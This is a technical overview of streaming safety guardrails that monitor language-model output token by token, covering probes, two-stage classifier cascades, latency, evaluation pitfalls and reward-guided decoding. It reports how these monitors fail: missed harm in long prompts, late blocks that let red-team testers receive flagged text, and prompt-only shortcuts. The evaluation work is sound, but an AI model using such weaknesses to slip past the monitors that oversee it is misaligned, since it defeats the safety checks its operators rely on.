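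To teach SentGuard to judge incomplete responses, Yu and colleagues built a dataset of about 61,500 full and partial conversations. For harmful responses, more of the partial versions ended near the first unsafe sentence. On one test set, training on partial responses raised the share of harmful responses flagged within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Averaged over the five sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless responses at some point. The two sentences are counted from the start of the response, not from the first unsafe sentence, so the result doesn't show how quickly SentGuard flags a response that turns harmful later.

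These tests don't settle the argument about tokens, because Yu and colleagues ran every guardrail at sentence ends, including the token-level Qwen3Guard-Stream. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard after training both further on each dataset. On three datasets, Qwen3Guard-Stream checked every token and SentGuard every sentence, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 was 0.5 to 2.7 points higher. On two others, both checked every ten tokens, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 was 6 to 10 points higher. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard-Stream because it is twice as large and because SentGuard's further training used only whole-response labels. Still, it gives no sign that checking every token reduces accuracy.

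Unstable token scores may have more to do with training labels than with the frequency of checks. Wei and colleagues trained two versions of their token-level guardrail, both of which checked every token. For the first, they copied the final label to every token, and the guardrail wrongly stopped 137 of 467 harmless responses. For the second, they gradually replaced the copied labels with targets based on the guardrail's scores from the previous round of training, so that the targets rose where those scores rose. False alarms fell to 38, but missed harmful responses increased from 10 to 31 out of 533.

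| Check after | Checks in a 160-token response | Time to write each chunk at 50 tokens per second | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 160 | 0.02 s | More chances of a false alarm |
| Every sentence | About 16 | 0.2 s on average, but uneven | Depends on punctuation |
| Every 10 tokens | 16 | 0.2 s | Can end in the middle of a phrase |

If a guardrail produces a score at each token, it is usually better to check every token, because the scores require no extra computation and the stopping rule can filter out isolated spikes. Checking after each sentence or fixed chunk suits a guardrail that has to write out a verdict. Fixed chunks make the delay predictable, which matters for code, tables and other text with irregular punctuation.

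### Reusing the base model's activations

A separate classifier has to process text that the base model has already processed. A probe avoids this by reading activations the base model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe's weighted sum takes one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

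On recorded attacks, a linear probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as robust as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did, so it would be a weaker choice as the only safeguard.

Other probes are larger. ShieldHead is a three-layer network with 92 million parameters that reads the final layer's activations at the latest token. *Kelp* uses only 20 million parameters but adds a memory. At each token, it compresses the activations into a shorter list of numbers and uses them to propose a new memory m_t. The updated memory is

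s_t = (1 − z) · s_(t−1) + z · m_t,

after which a small extrapolation step extends the latest change slightly. This has the same form as a moving average of scores, except that the weights in z depend on the text. Strong evidence of harm can change the memory quickly, while ambiguous text leaves most of it in place. A linear layer then turns the memory into a score.

*Kelp* reports an added delay of less than 0.5 ms per token. Wei and colleagues' guardrail has fewer parameters (15.6 million) but adds 2.3 ms per token. At each token, it chooses four of the base model's layers to read, combines them in order of depth, and updates a running state. The difference in delay may be partly due to the two teams using different GPUs, but many small operations in sequence can also take longer than one large one.

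Wei and colleagues report the most complete delay measurements. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without their guardrail on identical text, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token response. The system released each token only after it passed the check.

| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 104 ms | 127 ms |
| Time per later token | 18.8 ms | 21.1 ms |
| Total time | 19.3 s | 21.7 s |

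The first token is delayed about ten times as much as the later ones, probably because a token's activations don't exist until the base model has read that token, which happens in the step that produces the next one. Holding a token until a probe has checked it therefore adds one step at the start, about 19 ms here, however little compute the probe uses. A separate text classifier doesn't have to wait for that step.

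### What probes give up

A probe needs access to the base model's activations, which a company that uses a model through an API usually doesn't have. It also has to be retrained for each base model, since the same pattern of activations means something different in another model. *Kelp* took only about an hour to train for Qwen3-8B on 9,000 responses, but the operator also has to collect suitable responses and set the threshold again. A text guardrail such as StreamGuard can stay in place when the base model changes, though its accuracy and false-alarm rate may still shift.

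Probes can also fail on text much longer than their training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those probes monitored prompts, but averaging scores over a long response would cause the same problem. Suppose ten harmful tokens score +10 and the other 9,990 score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the harmful passage barely changes it.

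A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% when trained only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues then computed the weighted average within every window of ten tokens and used the highest result, which reduced misses to 3% but raised false alarms on ordinary long prompts from zero to 1.2%. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

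### Calling a stronger classifier only when needed

In a two-stage design, a score that takes little compute selects suspicious responses, and a slower, more accurate classifier makes the final decision. Since a flag from the first stage only leads to another check, the first stage's threshold can be low enough to flag many harmless responses.

The average cost per response is roughly

c_1 + e · c_2,

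where c_1 and c_2 are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of traffic sent to the second. In an early version from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c_2 = 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Making the first stage cheaper therefore saves the most. The production version uses a linear probe, which costs almost nothing, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses a weighted average of both logits.

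| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One large classifier on every exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

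The first two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than running one large classifier on every exchange. A newer, more efficient large classifier accounts for a factor of three, so the two-stage design itself contributed less than a factor of two. Switching to a probe then cut computation by another factor of eight. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems, but nothing in them suggests that the savings weakened protection. Some refused traffic was presumably harmful, so the refusal rates aren't false-alarm rates.

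In the production system, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sends to the second stage end in a refusal. The second stage can correct nearly all of the probe's false alarms, but it never receives the harmful responses that the probe misses. If the probe sends on 98% of harmful responses and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. A developer should therefore set the probe's threshold for high recall and rely on the second stage to keep refusals low.

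Kramár and colleagues send a prompt to a language model only when their probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range. Calling Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. In this design, the probe can also refuse a prompt by itself, which saves calls but means the language model never corrects the probe's most confident false alarms.

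### Hiding the delay with a buffer

The average delay can be small even when a few users wait much longer. If the second check takes 100 ms and 5.5% of responses need it, the average delay is 5.5 ms, but the affected users wait the full 100 ms.

The operator must decide what those users see during the check. If text keeps appearing at 50 tokens per second, they will see five more tokens before the check finishes. A five-token buffer would hide those tokens but would delay the first visible text of every response by 0.1 seconds. Pausing the display only when the probe flags a response avoids delaying the other responses, but it doesn't remove text the user has already seen.

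A buffer can also allow more evidence to accumulate before the stopping rule has to act, but only if the rule reacts within a few tokens. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, someone asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule a person's weight. The guardrail checked every token before showing it, but its score first crossed the threshold at token 105, after four taunts had appeared. Hiding everything up to that point would have required a buffer of about 100 tokens, or roughly two seconds at that model's speed.

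## Testing a streaming guardrail against one that reads the whole response

A streaming guardrail decides before the response is finished, so it has less evidence than a classifier that reads the whole text. How much accuracy this costs depends on what a tester measures. Three questions need separate tests:

- Is the final verdict right?
- Does it come in time?
- Does the guardrail react to the response, or only to the prompt?

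A guardrail could do well on the first two without reading any of the response, by stopping every answer to a suspicious prompt at the first word. It would be right whenever the model complies, and it would never be late. It would fail only when the model gives a harmless answer to such a prompt, and one of the main timing tests can't detect that failure because it contains no harmless answers.

### Is the final verdict right?

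Developers usually report F1 on six public sets of labelled English responses. A streaming guardrail counts as flagging a response if its stopping rule fires at any token. In the table, the Qwen3Guard-Gen models read the whole response, and the others are streaming guardrails. Kavumba et al. and Lenin et al. tested their own guardrails and took the Qwen figures from the Qwen team's published results.

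| Guardrail | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 92.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 83.1 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 82.6 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 87.5 | 80.4 |
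| StreamGuard, 8B | 84.5 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | 83.5 | 83.0 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 83.6 |

The two Qwen3Guard families give the cleanest comparison, because the same team built both on similar models. The streaming versions score 2.6 points lower on average at 4B and 3.1 points lower at 8B, though some of that gap may come from differences in training rather than from deciding early. The gap is under one point on BeaverTails but more than four on XSTest, which consists of answers to prompts that sound risky but are harmless. An answer about how to "kill" a computer process may look alarming for a few words before it becomes clearly harmless. A classifier that reads the whole answer can take the later words into account, but a streaming guardrail that flags the early ones has already stopped the response.

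StreamGuard recovers about half of the loss at 8B. Its training targets came from the 8B whole-response model, so it learned that model's policy directly. It was also trained on the official training splits of three of the six sets, which probably helped.

HaloGuard 2.0, with a tenth of the parameters, closes the gap on average only because it leads by a wide margin on HarmBench and SafeRLHF. On the other four sets, it averages 81.0, compared with 86.2 for the 4B whole-response model and 83.5 for the 4B streaming one.

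Lenin and colleagues also used the test sets while developing the guardrail. They collected the first-phase guardrail's errors, including those on these six sets, and discarded the ones they blamed on wrong labels or policy differences. They sorted the rest into types, such as innocent uses of alarming words, and generated new training responses of each type. They then filtered out copies and near-copies of the 12,347 test responses. So the guardrail trained on extra examples of the kinds of response it had misclassified, though not on the test responses themselves.

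Lenin and colleagues also chose the two thresholds on the same sets. The average of 83.3 with held-out thresholds corrects only for that choice, because errors from every part of the sets had already shaped the training data. The average rose from 72.8 to 83.6 after the corrective phase, and only a new test set could show how much of that gain carries over to other responses.

F1 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the version of SafeRLHF that Lenin and colleagues used, 55.2% of responses are harmful. A rule that flags everything has a precision of 55.2% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 71.1%, slightly higher than the 70.5% published for the 8B whole-response model. On WildGuardTest, where 16.7% of responses are harmful, the same rule has an F1 of only 28.6%. An F1 of 70% would be a respectable result there, even though it is below the baseline on SafeRLHF.

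Fang and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.3 for NExT-Guard on three of the sets, compared with 77.7 for the whole-response guardrail whose activations it reads. The advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where the scores are 88.8 and 63.2. On BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, NExT-Guard does worse by 3.6 and 2.2 points. The whole-response guardrail's 63.2 on SafeRLHF is close to its published score in "loose" mode, which treats controversial responses as safe. Its strict mode scores 70.5. NExT-Guard also chose its features using labelled samples from public safety benchmarks, so it may have picked up SafeRLHF's stricter policy. The result is therefore weak evidence that streaming improves accuracy.

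### Does the verdict come in time?

The Qwen team's timing set contains 813 harmful responses in which people marked the first harmful sentence. Kavumba and colleagues count a guardrail as on time if it stops the response by the end of that sentence, because harmful sentences often start with neutral words, which makes the first token a poor guess at where the harm begins.

| Guardrail | On time | Late | Never | Average F1 on the six sets | False alarms on XSTest |
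|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 81.9 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 80.4 | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 81.0 | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 0.3B | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 75.3 | 11.6% |

The on-time figures have no category for stopping too early, and no false alarm is possible on this set. A rule that stopped every response at its second token would be on time in essentially every case. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 responses. Only about 73 contain a complete harmless sentence before the harm, so the set can barely test whether a guardrail waits for the harm before stopping.

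The timing test does little to separate good guardrails from bad ones. The smallest StreamGuard stops slightly more responses on time than the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it has more than twice the false-alarm rate on XSTest and a much lower average F1.

A comparison between guardrails is fairer when they are set to the same false-alarm rate. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) does this for ToRA, a lightweight guardrail for language models that run on a user's own hardware. It tests each guardrail on the same 813 responses, with the false-alarm rate set to 5% or 1%.

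| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses detected at 5% false alarms | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay at 5% false alarms | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Median delay at 1% false alarms | 8.3 tokens | 17 tokens | 12 tokens |

Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% more than doubles Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay. A developer can shorten the delay by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms, so a delay reported without a false-alarm rate is not very informative.

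The choice of labeller can also affect the ranking. On a different benchmark, SingStreamBench, SingProbe came first with an AUC of 98.6%, ahead of Qwen3Guard-Stream at 94.5% and ToRA at 92.8%. *Run One, Get Two* notes that the same language model marked the onsets in this benchmark and labelled SingProbe's training data. SingProbe may have learned that model's labelling patterns as well as the difference between safe and harmful text. That probably doesn't fully explain its lead, since it also raised fewer false alarms on harmless responses from BeaverTails.

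### Why the share of text read is a poor measure

Some developers report how far into a response the guardrail stops it. Li and colleagues found that their Streaming Content Monitor read 18% of the tokens on average before it flagged a harmful response. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

These figures don't account for where the harm begins. Harmful responses in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. If the harm begins at word 10, the user reads about 65 words of it before the monitor stops the response, but if it begins at word 200, the monitor stops the response 125 words before anything harmful appears. The dataset labels every sentence, so the stopping points could have been compared with where the harm begins.

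Na reports that a streaming guardrail stopped harmful answers a median of 7% of the way through and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Na attributes this to harmful answers usually committing to their content in the first sentence or two. But then a guardrail that judged only the prompt would also stop them early and withhold most of the harmful text. Yu and colleagues improve on this by also reporting false alarms on harmless streams, but they too measure detection time from the start of the response.

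In tests of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, the block came too late in 1.17% of attempts. StreamGuard's 2.5% is a share of harmful responses, so the two figures aren't comparable. A late block can also be caused by something other than the classifier, as when an implementation error during outside testing of an early version let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

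A signed delay, the stop position minus the onset position, avoids most of these problems. Suppose four harmful responses have onsets at tokens 1, 1, 120 and 300, and each harmful sentence is 20 tokens long. Guardrail A always stops at token 2, and guardrail B stops eight tokens after the onset.

| Onset | A's signed delay | B's signed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | +1 | +8 |
| Token 1 | +1 | +8 |
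| Token 120 | −118 | +8 |
| Token 300 | −298 | +8 |

Both score 100% for stopping on time. The median delay would also hide the difference if most onsets were at the start, so a tester should report early and late onsets separately.

### Does the guardrail read the response?

A guardrail needs the prompt as context, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after a question about bread and possibly dangerous after one about explosives. But the guardrail is using the prompt as a shortcut if the prompt leads it to the same verdict whatever the model writes.

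A classifier can score moderately well on Li and colleagues' dataset by judging only the prompt. Of the 12,837 harmful responses, 12,677 answer harmful prompts, but so do 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones. The first row of the table gives the scores, calculated from these counts, of a rule that recognises harmful prompts perfectly and ignores the response. The second row is for a 7B classifier trained to judge complete responses, which Li and colleagues then ran on every prefix. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones.

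| | Harmful responses caught | Precision | Harmless responses let through | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only rule (calculated) | 98.8% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| Whole-response classifier, run on prefixes | 98.4% | 67.9% | 63.2% | 78.6% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.2% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 97.5% |

The first two rows are almost identical. One would expect matching totals if the classifier fired early on nearly every answer to a harmful prompt, but they don't prove that it relied on the prompt. The same classifier had a macro F1 of 92.8% when it read complete responses.

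The Streaming Content Monitor can't be relying on the prompt alone, because even if all its false alarms fell on harmless answers to harmful prompts, it would be flagging only about 6% of those answers. Many of these answers may be refusals, though, which a guardrail can recognise from the first few words. A harder test would use harmless answers that engage with the topic.

Lenin and colleagues built such a test from 332 matched pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer turns harmful partway through, and its safe twin never does. They fixed the set before generating any corrective training data, and none of its prompts appear in training. The first-phase guardrail, trained on responses that were nearly all either harmless or harmful from the first token, gave these results:

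| Which answers the guardrail stopped | Share of pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% | Correct |
| Both | 45.8% | A false alarm on the safe twin |
| Neither | 40.4% | Missed harm |
| Only the safe one | 0% | Reversed |

A guardrail that read only the prompt would get no pairs right, so the 13.9% shows that the response had some influence. In the other 86% of pairs, the response made no difference to the verdict. Lenin and colleagues also treat the absence of reversed pairs as a sign of the shortcut. They reason that a guardrail reading the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. This is weak evidence, because a guardrail that judged every response correctly would never reverse a pair either.

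The timing of the stops is more convincing. On the harmful answers, the guardrail typically fired 40 tokens before the harmful content began. In a later, intermediate version, 37.4% of the false alarms on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for harmless responses that this version later flagged and 0.24 for those it let through. The first token of an answer contains almost no information about its content, so most of that difference must come from the prompt.

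Only some of the benchmarks gave any warning. On HarmBench, where the prompts ask for harmful behaviour, the first-phase guardrail had an F1 of 91.6% and no false alarms. This is probably because the safe answers there are mostly refusals, which were common in its training data. Its F1 was only 68.0% on XSTest and 58.9% on WildGuardTest.

### What the repair cost

Retraining on matched answers and averaging the two models raised F1 by 17.4 points on XSTest and 13.0 on WildGuardTest, and cut false alarms across the six sets from 1,465 to 912. On WildGuardTest the false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the guardrail missed 30.1% of harmful responses, slightly more than before. On Aegis 2.0 it missed far fewer harmful responses than before, but its false-alarm rate stayed at about 27%.

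Averaging also undid part of the repair. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues compared an equally weighted average with the corrective model alone, using the same stopping rule for both. They measured onset recall, which is roughly the share of mid-response shifts into harmful content that the guardrail catches.

| | Onset recall | Average F1 on the six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of both models | 47.6% | 81.0 |
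| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

The corrective model gains 25 points of onset recall and loses 4.7 points of F1. Lenin and colleagues released an equal average, which favours benchmark scores, but they acknowledge that an operator who cares most about catching harm early may prefer a mixture closer to the corrective model. The trade-off suggests that the six benchmark sets don't measure how well a streaming guardrail detects a change from safe to harmful text, since most harmful responses in ordinary datasets contain no such change.

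It is unclear how many pairs the released guardrail gets right. Even a high score would need to be confirmed on other data, because the same process generated both the pairs and the corrective training data.

### Forecasting or prejudging?

A guardrail can be right to stop before the harmful passage begins. Fang and colleagues collected 300 responses in which the harmful passage was easy to locate and had people mark the harmful tokens. They then compared where the first marked token fell with where each guardrail stopped. NExT-Guard's stops were distributed much like the first human marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, stopped near the beginning of the response much more often.

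Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to isolated keywords, and some of their examples support this. Qwen3Guard-Stream fired too early even when it saw only the response, so the prompt can't have caused those errors. But they compare distributions rather than individual responses, so a guardrail could match the overall distribution while stopping half the responses too early and the other half too late. They also chose responses whose harm is easy to locate, which favours a method that looks for explicit harmful content.

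Kavumba and colleagues would argue that a guardrail need not wait for the onset of harmful content. StreamGuard forecasts how the response will end, so stopping before the onset can be correct. This argument doesn't apply to Qwen3Guard-Stream, because it learned from boundary labels. It partly applies to the Streaming Content Monitor, since Li and colleagues designed its training to teach it to anticipate what comes next.

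A good forecaster also uses the prompt, which is all it has before the first token. Unlike a guardrail that prejudges, it changes its score when the response provides new evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers here and below, that the base model complies with a certain request 30% of the time.

| Text so far | True risk | Forecaster | Prejudging guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
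| A clear refusal | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| "Sure. Step one is to" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Matched pairs can detect prejudging because a prejudging guardrail gives both answers similar scores throughout, while a forecaster's scores move apart as the texts do. Testers should record the scores as well as the stops, since a stop at the first token doesn't show how the scores would have changed as the guardrail read more.

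But a guardrail that forecasts well can still fail a matched pair. If the base model turns harmful after a certain opening nine times in ten, stopping there is reasonable, even if the safe response in the pair was the tenth case. Rollouts from the stopping point can show whether an early stop was justified. If the guardrail's scores at its early stops average 0.80, about 80% of the rollouts should end in harm. A rate of only 20% would mean the guardrail is prejudging rather than forecasting. Matched pairs are the better first check because they need no rollouts, but rollouts are needed to tell forecasting from prejudging.

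The evidence on StreamGuard is indirect. Its F1 is 89.9% on XSTest and 77.8% on WildGuardTest, the two sets where the first-phase HaloGuard did worst, so it probably does react to the response. Its low false-alarm rate on XSTest is less informative, because the prompts there are harmless and a guardrail could let the answers through based on the prompts alone.

### A test protocol

The following procedure tests a streaming guardrail against a whole-response classifier and covers all three questions.

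1. Fix the guardrail, its stopping rule and its thresholds. Then test it on responses that played no part in training, error analysis or the choice of thresholds.
2. Before the test, calibrate both classifiers to the same false-alarm rate, using harmless responses like those expected in deployment. Check the rate on separate responses. With 10,000 harmless responses, a true rate of 1% can be measured to within about 0.2 percentage points.
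3. Compare recall on harmful responses, separately for each test set. Also record what the streaming guardrail would have decided from its last token alone, calibrated to the same rate. The difference between that and its actual recall is the cost of deciding early. Any remaining difference from the whole-response classifier comes from the classifiers themselves.
4. Score two simple rules on the same data: one that flags everything and one that judges only the prompt. A guardrail that barely beats either has shown very little.
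5. Measure signed delay on responses with onsets at the beginning, in the middle and near the end, in roughly equal numbers. The people or models who mark the onsets should not have labelled the training data. Report early, on-time, late and missing stops for each group.
6. Run several hundred matched pairs in which the same model wrote both answers and the safe twin engages with the request instead of refusing. Report all four outcomes. With 332 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way.
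7. Sample at least 16 rollouts from each early stop, using the base model that the guardrail will protect. Compare the share that end in harm with the guardrail's average score at those stops.
8. Repeat the timing test on the complete serving system and count the harmful tokens that reach the user's screen.

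## Choosing each next token with a value or reward estimate

Steering changes which tokens the base model writes, whereas a guardrail stops a bad response. The most direct way to steer is tilting, which raises the probabilities of tokens that tend to lead to high-scoring responses and lowers those of other tokens before each token is chosen. An operator can change the steering strength at any time without retraining the model.

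### The tilted policy

A system that pursued only reward would write whatever text the reward model scores highest, including text that exploits its mistakes. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p is the distribution of steered responses and π is the base model's distribution, the objective is

E_p[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ π).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(y)/π(y)) over steered responses. It is zero when p and π are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β weakens the penalty, which makes the steering stronger.

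To find the best p, let Z be the average of exp(β · r) over the base model's responses, and let

p*(y) = π(y) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p*).

Only the second term depends on p, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p = p*. So the best steered model multiplies the probability of each whole response by exp(β · r) and rescales.

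A language model needs probabilities for single tokens. Add up p* over all responses that begin with the prefix and then v, and divide by the total for the prefix:

p*(v) = π(v) · W(prefix, v) / W(prefix), where W(prefix) = E[exp(β · r(x, y)) | prefix].

W is the average exponentiated reward over the base model's continuations. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing W exactly requires summing over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with length, so practical methods estimate W or replace it with something easier to compute.

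### Exponentiating the average instead

The usual replacement for the average of exp(β · r) is exp(β · V), where V is the ordinary value, or expected reward. This scores two tokens equally if their expected rewards match, even if one token's reward is certain and the other's varies widely. The average of exp(β · r) is higher for the token with the varying reward, because exp(β · r) grows faster as r increases.

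Suppose β = 1 and the base model is choosing among three tokens (all numbers are invented). Every continuation of A scores 1. Half of B's continuations score 3 and half score −1, depending on the token after B. Every continuation of C scores 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected reward, V | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| exp(V) | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Expected exponentiated reward, W | 2.72 | 10.23 | 1 |
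| Probability with the shortcut | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Probability with the exact tilt | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The exact tilt gives B more weight than A because the system will also steer the next token. After B, it will take the good branch 98% of the time, for an average score of 2.93. The shortcut scores A and B equally because it uses the average score expected if the base model continues unaided.

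With steering at both tokens, the exact tilt averages 2.24, the shortcut 1.58 and the unsteered model 0.80. After subtracting the KL penalty, the exact tilt is still higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.32 for the shortcut.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that the shortcut exactly solves a narrower problem, in which the objective counts the expected reward under the base model's own continuation and penalises only the change to the next token. The shortcut is therefore optimal for steering one token, but short-sighted when a system applies it at every token.

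If the final score is 0 or 1, as with a harmlessness label, there is no need for the shortcut. In that case

W = 1 + (exp(β) − 1) · V,

so an ordinary value estimate is enough to compute the exact tilt. The difference can be large. For two tokens with values of 0.9 and 0.5 and β = 5, the exact tilt favours the first by a factor of 1.8 and the shortcut by a factor of 7.4. As β increases, the exact factor approaches the ratio of the two values, which gives the earlier formula for sampling only successful responses. The shortcut's factor keeps growing without limit.

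### FUDGE, Controlled Decoding and ARGS

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) already used the ratio-of-values form. It multiplies each token's base probability by the predicted probability that the finished text will have a desired attribute, such as formality. By Bayes' rule, this gives the base model's distribution conditional on that attribute. The predictor learns from partial texts, each given the label of the finished text. To save computation, it scores only the 200 most likely tokens.

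FUDGE's hardest test gave the model the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line of ten syllables in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium never succeeded by itself. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, although FUDGE's text was less fluent than the original model's. The automatic checker was strict, passing Shakespeare's own lines only 45% of the time. One of FUDGE's lines had to rhyme with "fear" and ended "That's pretty clear". Without "pretty", "clear" would have come too early for the metre. A score based only on the text so far would have given no basis for preferring "pretty".

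Controlled Decoding extended this approach from attributes to any numerical reward. Mudgal and colleagues trained the value model in two ways. The first, like FUDGE, trains it to predict a sampled response's final reward from each prefix. The second trains its value for each prefix to match the average of its own predicted values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This second method relies on the fact that a true value doesn't change on average when the base model samples the next token, and it doesn't require new rollouts.

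Steering each token gave more reward for a given KL divergence than several methods that retrain the base model when the reward was the length of the response. It gave little improvement over those methods when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, though selecting whole blocks with the same value models worked much better. Poor value estimates probably explain part of the small improvement. On pairs of finished responses, the two value models agreed with human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from.

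Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, left out the value model altogether. They appended each of the k most likely tokens to the prefix, ran an ordinary reward model on the result and chose the token with the highest

log π(v) + w · r(prefix, v),

where w sets the strength of the steering. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and k = 10, this raised the average reward on a standard dialogue dataset by 19.56% compared with always taking the most likely token. GPT-4 preferred the steered response or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons. The first figure flatters the method, because the same reward model both steered and graded the responses. Reward also fell again once w was too large, which Khanov and colleagues attribute to the pursuit of short-term rewards.

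### Why a response-level reward model can misjudge prefixes

ARGS uses the reward model on text it was never trained to judge. Such models usually learn from pairs of finished responses in which people preferred one, y_w, to the other, y_l. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The reward model's training loss doesn't include unfinished prefixes, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a model can therefore minimise it while giving those prefixes arbitrary scores. Their proof writes a response's score as the sum of its tokens' contributions. The training data constrain these sums, but there are many more contributions than sums, so the data don't determine the individual contributions.

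Suppose there are only two possible responses, one beginning with "Yes" and one with "No". The three reward models below all give the first response a score of 2 and the second a score of 0, so they have the same training loss, 0.127 for a pair in which people preferred the first response. The base model chooses each opening half the time, and w = 1.

| Reward model | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Chance of "Yes" after tilting |
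|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Third | −3 | 4 | 0.1% |

The first model's scores give the exact tilt, because each opening leads to only one response. The second model's scores don't affect which opening is chosen. The third model's scores steer almost every response towards the worse answer, and nothing in the training data can reveal this.

The theorem shows only what can happen. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so its prefix scores will rarely be as misleading as the third model's. ARGS did beat unsteered sampling in all three reward comparisons that Rashid and colleagues ran on summaries, dialogue and general instructions.

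They also asked two people to judge 40 pairs of summaries. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of pairs of complete summaries, but on only 43% to 50% of pairs cut at a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. That is no better than chance, but each group had only about ten pairs, and people may also find it hard to judge an incomplete summary.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) found in *GenARM* that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses grew longer, and they had to lower w from 1.5 to 0.4 to prevent it.

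### Training the reward model on prefixes

The most direct fix is to include prefixes in training. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same length and applied the same loss, assuming that people who prefer a response also prefer its beginning. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that people would prefer the full response that began with the first prefix. The score is therefore a prediction about the full response, based on how responses in the training data continued.

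A separate reward model scored the method, called PARGS, on 100 prompts per task. Best-of-N generated ten responses per prompt. DPO (direct preference optimization) fine-tunes the base model on preference pairs. Higher scores are better, but scores in different columns can't be compared.

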